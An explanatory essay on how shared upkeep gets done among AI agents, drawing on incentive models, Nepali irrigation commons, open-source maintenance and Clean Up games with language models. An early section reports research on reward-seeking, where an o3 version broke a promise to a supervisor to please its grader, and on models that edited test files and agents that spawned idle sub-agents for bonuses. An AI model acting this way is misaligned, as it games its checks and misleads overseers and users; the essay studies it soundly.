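The multitask model assumes that an agent responds to what its evaluator measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more responsive to its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run that included no safety training.

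The researchers changed each version's beliefs by training copies of it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users who prefer the opposite, such as double quotation marks. A second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a style showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have adopted the grader's style just because it assumed that users wanted it too.

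The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) on three style choices, using 36 copies of each version. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. Results were mixed on longer agentic coding tasks.

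In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they described a grader that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The method also detected a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That model shifted towards the grader's style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

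These results show growing attention to the grader, but the researchers didn't measure whether the models cleaned up or documented anything. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A model that follows its grader might even do more upkeep than others if it believed the grader checked for it. The same method could test this by giving one copy of the model documents that describe a grader that rewards cleanup, and the other copy documents that describe a grader that penalizes it.

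### Unrewarded habits and token upkeep

The main objection to applying the multitask model here is that a language model's behaviour doesn't come only from reward. Models first learn from human text, and the habits and norms they pick up from it may lead them to do unrewarded work, as with the agents that did one another favours their own tasks didn't require. Some norms also survive training on task results. At every stage of training that Zarov and colleagues tested, at least 99 percent of the agents acting as engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report.

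Wang and Huang allow for this with a parameter λ, the degree to which the evaluation drives an agent's behaviour instead of the developer's real goal. The agent values work that the evaluation doesn't cover at 1 − λ times its true value. In the ten-hour example, an agent with λ = 0.8 would value documentation at a fifth of its true value and spend one hour on it without a bonus, the same amount of time that a bonus of 0.2 produces. With λ = 0.5 it would spend two hours. Their theorem requires only that λ be above zero, so it predicts some neglect but doesn't show that the neglect is large.

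Whether such habits last depends on how they relate to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for behaviour that the reward doesn't target. If s is the amount of the behaviour in an attempt and ω is the factor by which a training update changes that attempt's probability, the average amount changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The behaviour becomes more common if the attempts that include it tend to score well for other reasons, and rarer if they tend to score badly. Suppose an agent updates the documentation in 20 percent of its attempts, and those attempts score slightly lower because they take longer. If one training update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 0.96 and the probability of the others by 1.01, the share falls to 19.2 percent. After 50 training updates with the same relative effect, it would fall to about 2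 percent. Without a time penalty, the formula predicts no systematic change, and if documenting the code helps the agent pass its tests, the habit should spread. Soubki and colleagues checked the formula on other traits, such as a small model's tendency to follow a user's wrong hints, so how quickly upkeep habits fade in practice is still unknown.

Rewarding upkeep directly has the opposite risk, that the agent may produce only a token version of it. A test that checks nothing always passes and still raises the number of tests. Suppose the owner awards 1.1 points for each page of documentation, expecting a page to take an hour. An agent that can pad out a page in 15 minutes earns 4.4 points an hour, and could fill its ten hours with 40 useless pages.

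Similar gaming has occurred with other rewards. The cheating models from Redwood Research learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes lead agents that collect a bonus for parallel work by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noted that an employer should weaken an incentive when the worker can manipulate the measure and wastes resources by doing so. A stronger bonus is safer when it depends on results that are harder to fake, such as whether a new test catches a planted bug or whether the next agent finishes sooner with the document than without it.

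## Studies of human commons: how shared upkeep gets done

The theory so far is about people or agents who each decide alone, but people who share a pasture or a canal can also agree on rules. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle as possible. The owner of an extra cow gets everything it earns, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. If the cow earns 10 and does 20 worth of damage, spread evenly over ten herdsmen, its owner gains 8 and the group as a whole loses 10. Every herdsman has the same reason to add cattle, so the herd grows until the grass is gone.

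Many readers concluded that governments had to step in to save such resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases of fishers, herders and irrigators who had maintained shared resources for long periods under their own rules. She didn't think groups always manage this. In later work, she and her colleagues found that the pessimistic predictions held up well among people who didn't know one another and couldn't communicate effectively, conditions that also apply to some groups of AI agents.

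Hardin's herdsmen overuse a shared pasture, which is a different problem from neglecting upkeep. Agents can overuse a workspace too, for example by filling a shared test server with their own runs. A quota would limit that, but it wouldn't make an agent delete its old access key. Irrigation canals have both problems, because a farmer can take a neighbour's water or stay at home when the canal needs cleaning.

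### Canal cleaning in Nepal

Rice farmers in the hills of Nepal rely on canals that carry stream water along steep slopes. Floods damage the brush and stone dams at the intakes, and landslides block the channels, so the water soon stops if nobody makes repairs. *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* (Ostrom, 2002) compares 183 systems managed by farmers with 48 managed by a government agency. Fifty-three percent of the farmers' systems delivered adequate and predictable water to the fields at the far end of the canal, compared with 11 percent of the agency's. The farmers' systems were also generally in better repair, lost less water along the way and supported more intensive cropping, although most of the agency's systems had metal gates and cement-lined canals.

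The researchers coded 135 existing case studies on a common form, then visited 80 systems to fill gaps, check the coding and add new cases. The original sample had few large farmer-managed systems or small agency-managed ones, so they added more of both. The farmers' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for size and slope. But nobody assigned the systems to farmers or the agency at random. Some groups of farmers may also have failed so early that no canal was left to study, which would make farmer management look better than it is.

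Systems with permanent intakes of cement and steel performed worse than those with temporary dams. Ostrom suggests that this is because farmers near a temporary dam need help from those downstream to keep rebuilding it, so they have to let enough water through. A permanent dam removes that dependence. The refund agent in the online shop is like an upstream farmer with a permanent dam. It needs nothing from the discount agent, so it has no reason of its own to consider how its switch to cents affects discounts.

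*A comparative description of two farmer-managed irrigation systems in Nepal* (Martin and Yoder, 1988) explains how farmers maintained two canal systems, which Martin and Yoder studied for 20 months in 1981–83. Raj Kulo had 159 members and a 3-kilometre canal, and Thulo Kulo had 105 members and a 6.5-kilometre canal. Before each monsoon, members spent two to three weeks repairing the dam and clearing silt and weeds. Including emergency repairs, maintenance averaged about 1,700 person-days a year in Raj Kulo and 2,100 in Thulo Kulo, or roughly 11 and 20 days per member.

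| | Raj Kulo | Thulo Kulo |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | One worker a day per half hectare of rice land | One worker a day per share of the water |
| Emergency work | One worker per household | One worker per household |
| Monsoon patrol | Members take turns in pairs | Two paid men, every day |
| Fine for missing a routine day (1982) | 6 rupees | 10 rupees, about a day's wage |

In both systems, a secretary recorded attendance and each member's entitlement to water. Thulo Kulo also divided its members into seven groups, each on call for repairs on one day of the week. When a patrol found a breach, everyone knew whose job it was to repair it, so nobody had to wait for a volunteer.

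Members who refused to pay a fine could lose their water. In one of Thulo Kulo's early years, a man missed several days of emergency work and wouldn't pay, so other members took his cooking pots and threatened to sell them. He paid within a day or two. Martin and Yoder heard that members paid every fine.

Both canals worked well. During maize planting in 1983, after a round of cleaning, more than 80 percent of the water that entered Thulo Kulo's canal reached the fields 6.5 kilometres away. Over the 1982 rice season, a branch at the far end received 20.6 percent of the system's water, close to the 21.8 percent it was entitled to. But we can't tell from two successful cases which of their shared rules mattered most.

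It helped that the farmers could withhold the water, which gave each household a private reason to contribute, much like the members-only benefits that Olson recommended. The owner of a repository can't withhold a corrected instruction file, because every session loads it.

### Ostrom's principles in a workspace of agents

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups shared, but gave up because the rules varied too much. The cases contained 112 different rules about who could harvest what, where and when. The groups that lasted shared only broader features, which Ostrom called design principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles. Two thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems followed most of them and failed systems did not. The principles most relevant to upkeep are duties proportional to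 benefits, monitoring, graduated sanctions and a say in the rules.

In Thulo Kulo, households owed maintenance work in proportion to their benefits. A household with two shares sent two workers for each day of routine maintenance, and a household with one share sent one. To copy this, a workspace would need to track how much each agent uses it. An agent with thirty tasks in the repository would then owe three times as much upkeep as an agent with ten.

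An agent usually has no stake in the workspace, and the history of the Raj Kulo canal suggests that this matters. Tenants once farmed most of the canal's land, and they were reluctant to invest in the canal because they might lose their fields. They spent each year's fines on a feast. After land reforms in 1957 and 1964 made them owners, they spent the fines on improving the canal. An agent that will never return to a repository has even less reason than a tenant to invest in it. Proportional duties may therefore make more sense for the companies or departments whose agents share the workspace, since they will still be there to benefit.

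**Monitoring.** In the systems that lasted, the monitors were users or answered to the users. They checked people's contributions and the condition of the resource, as the canal groups did with their attendance records and daily patrols. A shared workspace could combine a log of each agent's actions with a regular search for leftover keys and outdated paths.

Automatic logs make agents easier to monitor than farmers in some ways, but missing work can be harder to detect. A farmer patrolling a canal can see a breach, but a note that the refund agent never wrote leaves no visible gap. The farmer also has a reason to look carefully because his rice depends on the canal, while a monitoring agent may lose nothing by missing a fault. If the monitor is a copy of the agents it checks, it may overlook the same things they do.

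Under the principle of **graduated sanctions**, penalties start low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules. Both canal groups had small fines and harsher measures, but they used the harsher measures against members who refused to pay rather than those who were repeatedly absent. SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal* (2025), which draws largely on fieldwork from the 1980s, adds that Raj Kulo restored a household's water once it had paid its fine or made up the work.

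Such penalties depend on the offender still being there next season and remembering the last fine. But a new copy of an agent may have no memory of an earlier warning and no reputation to protect, and its operator can give it a new name. The nearest equivalent to cutting off a farmer's water is refusing to merge an agent's pull request until it has removed its key, which can work within a single session. Penalties for repeated neglect would have to apply to something that lasts, such as the model's training or the company that runs the agent. Researchers have also begun to test sanctions among language models in laboratory games.

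The size of the penalty matters too. Raj Kulo's fine was lower than Thulo Kulo's, so a member with well-paid work elsewhere could gain by staying away and paying it. Similarly, if the agent that lost 6 minutes by doing the cleanup were optimizing, it would skip the cleanup and accept any penalty smaller than that loss.

**A say in the rules.** Members of both systems met each May to plan maintenance and amend the rules. At Raj Kulo's meeting in 1983, members with little water objected that they had to send as many workers to an emergency as members with much more. The group kept the rule but agreed to declare an emergency only for genuine ones.

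Farmers who used Raj Kulo's drainage water owed no work and had no vote. Almost no low-caste households could get water for rice, because they couldn't afford irrigated land. Accounts differ on how the system's leader was chosen. Martin and Yoder report that members elected the leader, while SES Library describes the post as hereditary.

For agents, a say in the rules could mean permission to propose changes to instruction files and tests. This would be useful mainly because agents come across problems the owner hasn't seen. In the pyflow experiment, for instance, some agents reported the outdated instruction, although none corrected it. But an agent trying to finish quickly might also propose removing a check that slows it down, so a person should approve the changes.

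These findings don't imply that agents should govern themselves. Farmers knew their own canals and depended on the harvest, whereas an agent may be new to the repository. A workspace owner also has far more control over agents than an irrigation agency has over farmers, because the owner can directly change the agents' instructions and permissions.

### Who enforces the rules

Enforcing the rules is also work that benefits others. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied such enforcement in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money to keep or contribute to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 units while the group gained 0.6 overall. If everyone contributed everything, each person ended with 32 units, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

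In some rounds, members could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from any of them. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so nobody met the same person twice. Punishers therefore couldn't benefit if the person they punished contributed more later, so a purely self-interested player would never have punished anyone. Many participants punished others anyway, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

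The punishers were providing a public good, because the benefit went to the people whom the offender met next. An agent that maximized only its own payoff would leave punishment to others, just as it would leave the cleanup to them. Reporting another agent's leftover key takes time away from the reporting agent's own task, even if it takes less time than tracing what the key does and removing it safely.

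The canal groups either rewarded people for enforcing the rules or required them to do it. Thulo Kulo paid its patrol, while Raj Kulo's members had to take turns patrolling. In December 1982, Raj Kulo also appointed two members to collect unpaid fines and let them keep 6 percent of the money. In both systems, the leader and secretary owed less canal work in return for their time. A workspace could similarly give one agent the job of monitoring, with its own time allowance and a reward for the faults it finds. Someone would still have to check the monitor, though perhaps only occasionally, much as Raj Kulo's members reviewed the accounts once a year.

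### When the same few people volunteer

Shared work can get done and still fall on the same few people. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied tasks that help an organization but do little for the career of whoever does them, such as serving on a faculty senate committee at a large public university. When the university emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for volunteers, 7.0 percent of the women and 2.6 percent of the men agreed. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5 percent of committee members.

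To investigate why, the researchers had 150 students play a version of the volunteer's dilemma in groups of three. If nobody clicked a button within two minutes, each player earned $1. If one player clicked it, that player earned $1.25 and the others earned $2. Groups found a volunteer 84 percent of the time, but that rate doesn't show who volunteered. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

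The gap disappeared when the researchers invited only women or only men to a session. Men and women then each volunteered about 2.7 times, and all-male groups succeeded about as often as all-female ones. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the gap in mixed groups came from a shared expectation that women would volunteer, not from women being more generous.

In another experiment, a fourth player saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. In mixed groups, these players asked any given woman 39 percent of the time and any given man 27 percent. Of those asked, 76 percent of women and 51 percent of men agreed, while 14 percent of either sex volunteered without being asked. Groups succeeded 93.5 percent of the time, so asking one person seems to work well, but it also gave more of the work to women, who were more likely to agree.

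The pattern isn't the same everywhere. Choi, Jung and Kim (2026), in *Experience in the Same-Gender Environments and Low-Promotability Tasks*, adapted the game for students in South Korea and found no overall gap in mixed groups. When participants imagined being a supervisor choosing among two women and one man, about half picked the man, compared with the third expected by chance.

Public recognition can also change who volunteers. *Using social recognition to address the gender difference in volunteering* (Banerjee and Mustafi, 2020) reports an experiment in India in which groups got a volunteer 72 percent of the time when players used invented names. When the volunteer's real name appeared with congratulations and recorded applause, the figure rose to 83 percent and the gap between women's and men's volunteering was no longer significant. Naming only the people who had not volunteered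 raised the figure to 86 percent, but the gap remained. It is unclear whether recognition would have any such effect on a language-model agent, especially one that won't remember it in the next session.

How tasks are divided among people can affect who gets promoted. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial in explaining why women early in their careers received fewer promotions than men.

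Something similar could happen to an AI agent, even though it has no career. Suppose one of the shop's five agents agrees to requests more readily than the others, so a managing agent sends it most of the upkeep. The work gets done, but that agent delivers fewer features. An owner who judges agents by the features they deliver may replace it, and so lose the agent that was doing most of the upkeep. Open-source projects that depend on a few maintainers run a similar risk when one of them leaves.

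Babcock and colleagues suggest taking turns or assigning such tasks at random when people have similar skills. Copies of one model usually do, and a simple program could manage the rota. If skills differ, Babcock and colleagues argue that an organization should prefer to give these tasks to whoever is least able to do its more important work. But that may not suit verification, because an agent that is poor at writing features may also be poor at finding faults in them.

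## Studies of open-source software: what maintainers do and what goes undone

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Its projects resemble a workspace shared by AI agents in that people who may never meet change the same files. Each project has maintainers, many of them volunteers, who review proposed changes, decide which to merge, fix faults and publish new versions.

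### Free to copy, costly to maintain

The canal groups in Nepal could cut off a member's water. Maintainers can't cut off their users in the same way, because an open-source licence makes the code a public good that anyone may keep using.

In *Roads and Bridges* (2016), Nadia Eghbal found that many companies built their products on open-source projects, few of which had much funding or support. The Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers* draws on Eghbal's report to warn that thousands of critical projects are at risk of too little maintenance. In *Working in Public* (2020), Eghbal argued that the scarce resource is maintainers' attention. A million people can download a library without taking up its maintainers' time, but every question, bug report and proposed change uses some of it. Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging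 it takes maintainers more effort than it is worth to them.

Open-source projects therefore have the same two problems as canals. Contributors can overuse the maintainers' attention, as Hardin's herdsmen overuse the pasture, and users can leave the maintenance to others. Most users never pay. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, brought in about $2.4 million in 2024. The figure comes from an article by six experts for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarized in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

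GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) lists learning, visibility and career benefits among contributors' private motives. A new feature probably serves these motives better than a corrected page of documentation. In GitHub's 2017 Open Source Survey, 93 percent of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, but 60 percent of contributors said they rarely or never worked on it. Lack of credit may be only part of the reason, since writing good documentation also takes knowledge that newcomers don't have.

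### Underproduction in Debian

Volunteers choose their own tasks, and no rising price draws them to the work users need most. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, measured how badly volunteers' work can diverge from users' needs. They call software underproduced when its quality is low relative to its importance. They studied Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of packages, whose maintainers mostly configure and test software that other people wrote.

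To rank 21,902 packages by importance, Champion and Hill counted installations on about 200,000 computers whose owners had agreed to share this information. To rank them by quality, they used the speed at which maintainers dealt with bugs, drawing on Debian's record of 461,656 bug reports but leaving out wish-list requests. Many bugs were still open, and ignoring those would have made slow maintainers look faster than they were. Champion and Hill therefore used a survival model, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The rate at which maintainers close bugs of age t is

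λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx + q)

where λ₀(t) is a baseline rate for all of Debian, x is the severity of the bug and q shows how fast the package's maintainers work. With a q of 0.69, they close bugs at twice the rate of a package with a q of zero. Two thirds of the packages had ten or fewer bugs, too few for a reliable estimate on their own, so the model pulls the estimates for such packages towards the Debian average.

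Both rankings run from 1, for the fewest installations or the slowest fixes, to 21,902. The underproduction factor is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

U = ln(importance rank / quality rank)

A package with an importance rank of 20,000 and a quality rank of 2,000 has an underproduction score, U, of ln(10), or about 2.3. The score would be zero if the ranks were equal and −2.3 if they were swapped. Champion and Hill calculated U for 4,000 plausible values of each package's quality, q, and called a package underproduced only if the middle 95 percent of the results lay above zero. At least 4,327 packages, about one in five, met this test.

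The most underproduced package was GNOME Power Manager, which controls a computer's power settings, and 19 of the worst 30 were related to desktop use. Champion and Hill note that such software may be hard to maintain, so slow repairs don't prove that volunteers avoided the work.

To check the measure, they counted how often someone other than the designated maintainer had updated a package, which Debian's developers regard as a sign of trouble. Their model predicted about 0.05 such updates for a package with a U of zero and 0.50 for one with a U of 5. This only partly supports the measure, because packages with many users and slow repairs would attract outside help anyway.

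The measure has other gaps. It compares packages only with one another, so it would not show neglect that affected all of Debian equally. It treats a bug as closed once the Debian maintainer has forwarded it to the software's original developers, whether or not they fix it. It also misses faults that nobody has reported.

Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, found that packages with more contributors were at higher risk of underproduction, and that packages with a declared team of maintainers did no better than others. This could happen if each contributor waited for another to act, but also if complicated packages need more contributors and take longer to repair. The people who worked on bugs in underproduced packages tended to be the best connected in the community, so some of the repair work may fall on developers who are already busy elsewhere.

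### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

The "truck factor" of a project is the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would leave it unable to continue. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub by removing the main authors one at a time until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65 percent of the projects, removing one or two authors was enough. The method counts only who wrote the code, so we can learn little from it about who reviews changes or answers questions.

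OpenSSL had slightly more maintainers than that, but far too few for its importance. Most encrypted websites relied on this library in 2014, when researchers announced the Heartbleed flaw, which exposed private data, including millions of health records. Champion and Hill (2021) report that only four core developers, all volunteers, were maintaining it. They also cite Walden's finding that OpenSSL had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than afterwards. The earlier count was probably low because few people were looking for bugs, so the number of faults that agents report may be a poor measure of the condition of their shared workspace.

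Lasse Collin had for years maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several accounts complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021, gradually took over much of the work, including releasing new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into two releases. Neither Collin nor the distributors who packaged XZ Utils noticed. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins had become slower.

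OpenSSL lacked thorough checking of important code. XZ Utils had a willing helper, but no one had enough time to check what the helper released. Bug-fix speed would have been a poor guide to the danger of unchecked releases, because a helpful newcomer normally speeds up repairs.

### The review queue since generative AI

AI tools have since made it much quicker to write a change. In the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a survey published in October, developers reported saving between 19 and 52 percent of their time, depending on the task. Respondents also estimated that one in four pull requests was "AI slop", low-quality work produced with AI. For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31 percent. In a blog post with the same title, Carter, the foundation's head of research, adds that 64 percent of the maintainers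 of these large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Submissions often look clean at first but lack proper testing or don't fit the rest of the program.

These figures are impressions rather than counts. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the one-in-four figure rests on estimates from 111 of the 234 respondents, whom the foundation recruited through its own and its partners' channels. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also found that burnout was the top concern in large projects, but the margin was narrow, since 63 percent of their maintainers named burnout and 60 percent named the quality of contributions.

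Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Most added code rather than removing it, and maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. But the trend depends on what maintainers chose to label, and some justified the label only by saying that a change looked AI-generated. The later fall could mean that contributions improved, or that maintainers stopped labelling slop or closed their projects to strangers. The developer Bleasel (2026) writes in *The value of open source* that a growing number of maintainers no longer accept pull requests at all.

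AI can also speed up reviewing. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use it to help vet contributions, and users of AI put the saving in review time at more than 40 percent, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. But faster reviews don't necessarily mean less reviewing. If AI saves a share w of the time needed to write a change and a share r of the time needed to review it, and contributors spend as many hours writing as before, the total review time is multiplied by

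(1 − r) / (1 − w)

With w at 52 percent and r at 40 percent, the result is 0.60/0.48, or 1.25. Maintainers would spend a quarter more time on reviews, even though each review would be faster. The increase would be larger if AI also attracted new contributors, and 71 percent of maintainers in the survey said AI makes it easier for new contributors to start.

The effort of writing a change used to screen contributions. Wiles (2026), who is on the steering council of the popular web framework Django, calls this effort a "natural gating mechanism" in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*. Few people would spend a whole day writing a patch unless they badly needed it, but if it takes ten minutes, people will also send patches that matter little to them. The average submission can then become less useful even if no contributor has become more careless.

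Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and a good change is worth 60 minutes to the project. If 80 of 100 pull requests are good, reviewing all of them takes 3,000 minutes and yields 4,800. If only 40 are good, reviewing all of them still takes 3,000 minutes but yields only 2,400, so the maintainers would do better to review none. An automatic check could make reviewing worthwhile again. If it rejected three quarters of the bad changes and mistakenly rejected a tenth of the good ones, 36 good and 15 bad changes would remain. Reviewing those would take 1,530 minutes and yield 2,160, though the project would lose four good changes.

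Django uses a simple version of this approach, automatically closing pull requests that don't follow its guidelines and telling the contributor what to fix. Wiles reports that it works surprisingly well. The sender can also do the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to six open-source projects.

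Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, views AI contributions more favorably than many of these accounts do. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The first AI-written fixes he saw were often wrong or only hid the symptoms. Over the past year, most have come close to what was needed, and users who would once have sent a bug report now send a detailed fix. Agents still tend to take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library, so he has AI tools review each change before he reads it. The tools often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears, de Icaza sometimes finishes an important fix himself.

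SwiftTerm is only one library, and its maintainer is willing to pay for the AI reviews. De Icaza acknowledges that this is harder to organize in large projects with a few overstretched maintainers. Quality has also improved at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2025 its maintainer complained of being overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026, according to Zorz, the project had stopped receiving them and was getting more and more good reports, almost all written by people with AI's help. The ACM experts accept that quality may improve but argue that a person still has to assess the extra volume.

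Rules about AI can discourage useful work as well as slop. When de Icaza sent a small, tested fix to Godot, an open-source game engine, and disclosed that he had used AI, the project rejected it under its AI policy. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements in its own copy of Godot, and he says teams in this position keep their patches to themselves. Such rules also penalize contributors who disclose their use of AI. In a survey by the CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software projects, more than half of respondents wanted contributors to always disclose AI assistance, but Vanderose found that only 14 percent of those who sent suspected slop had disclosed it.

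Even good AI tools may weaken the motives that keep volunteers going. Traditionally, a developer who got stuck with a library would read its documentation, ask a question in public and sometimes contribute a fix. This made maintainers visible, which brought them reputation and consulting work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI replaces much of this contact. In the model, as described by LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, open source loses its ability to sustain itself even as developers produce more software than ever. Maintainers worry about more than income. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) recounts a discussion of AI at the 2026 EuroPython conference, in which fifteen maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection.

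### How far agents resemble volunteers

Agents don't get tired or need a reputation, so burnout and lost visibility can't explain why they neglect upkeep. They also don't usually choose their own tasks. If nobody is looking after an important file, the workspace's owner can assign an agent to it and pay for the hours, which Debian can't do with its volunteers.

The owner still has to know which files need attention, and a version of Champion and Hill's comparison could help. It would rank files by how many sessions use them and by how long their known faults go unfixed. The pyflow instruction file, which every session loaded and no agent corrected, would rank as badly underproduced. But someone would first have to collect the faults that agents mention in their final reports, because the ranking can only count recorded faults.

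Turnover is a bigger problem among agents than among volunteers. Collin knew XZ Utils for years and could have explained it to a successor. A coding agent often loses what it has learned when its task ends, unless it has written it down. When the refund agent switched the shop's prices to cents, the relevant code had a truck factor of one, and the agent that wrote it was about to finish its task.

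An owner who is short of reviewers can also run more copies of a reviewing agent, while an open-source project has to hope for more volunteers. The extra copies make reviewing less of a bottleneck, provided they don't all miss the same faults. But reviewing may need to grow faster than writing, since going from five features to ten in the shop would raise the number of pairs that could clash from 10 to 45. Someone also has to decide what the shop should do when two good changes conflict, and de Icaza regards such editorial decisions as the maintainer's job however good the tools become.

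The imbalance that open-source maintainers describe can therefore arise among agents too, since AI has reduced the effort of producing a change faster than the effort of accepting one. Unlike maintainers, a workspace owner can address this by deducting review time from the score of the agent that wrote the change. If the owner deducted the 30 minutes that a reviewer spends on each pull request, an agent optimizing its score would submit only those it expected to add more than the deduction. If the deduction depended on the actual review time, the agent would also have a reason to make its changes easier to review.

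## Laboratory games in which AI agents choose between cleaning and harvesting

Records from open-source projects seldom show whether people skipped a task because of the effort or for some other reason. The effort explanation is easier to test in a laboratory game, where the experimenter decides what an agent gives up by taking each action and who benefits. The game closest to workspace upkeep is Clean Up, in which several agents share an orchard and a river. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects and nothing for cleaning the river. But waste keeps building up in the river, and apples grow more slowly as the water gets dirtier. Above a certain level of pollution, none grow at all. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) explains that an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning, so it gives up apples now for a later benefit that everyone shares.

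Clean Up comes from research on reinforcement learning. Edward Hughes and colleagues studied this kind of dilemma in 2018, and in 2021 Joel Leibo and colleagues included the game in Melting Pot, a collection of social games for testing agents. Researchers now also give Clean Up to language models, which play from written instructions without training on the game.

### Eight models by the river

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a harder version. Each team had five copies of one model, and the copies couldn't message one another. Each agent was told that only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score, that cleaning helped everyone and that apples went to whoever reached them first. Each team played five 400-step trials on the same map. Between trials, each agent kept a record of what its tools had done and a short list of lessons it had written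 for itself.

To clean, the agents had to turn dark waste into medium, medium into light and light into water, using a different tool for each change. An agent made a tool by picking up two basic parts in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible orders worked, and the agents had to discover them by trial and error. Guo and colleagues sampled three combinations of map, waste colour and tool rules, so the results for each model come from only three series of five trials.

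To check that individual and group interests conflicted in the game, researchers told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. A selfish agent earned more than a group-minded one when its four teammates were group-minded, but less when they were selfish, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. This makes the game more like a volunteer's dilemma than a cleanup problem in which an agent always earns more by not cleaning.

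### Specialization and free riding

Guo and colleagues measured how widely each team shared the work with the effective number of cleaners. If s₁ to s₅ are the five agents' shares of all the waste tiles cleared, this number is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

The effective number of cleaners is 5 if each of the five agents does a fifth of the cleaning and 1 if one agent does it all. If one agent does 60 percent and the other four do 10 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and the effective number is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5.

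This number fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, which was still learning to use the tools. But a falling number doesn't prove that agents were free riding. A team that clears 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 tiles has the same effective number as one that clears 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5, although it cleans twice as much. The measure also appears to leave out the work of an agent that lightens dark waste for a teammate to finish, because it counts only cleared tiles.

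Guo and colleagues compared each team's total cleaning in the second and fifth trials. They left out the first trial because the agents were still learning the tools.

| Model | Total cleaning | Apples collected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly lower | Steady or higher | Specialization |
| Gemma 4 31B | Still high | Steady or higher | Specialization |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Clearly lower | Lower | Free riding |
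| GLM-5.3-Flash | Slightly lower | Lower | Unclear |

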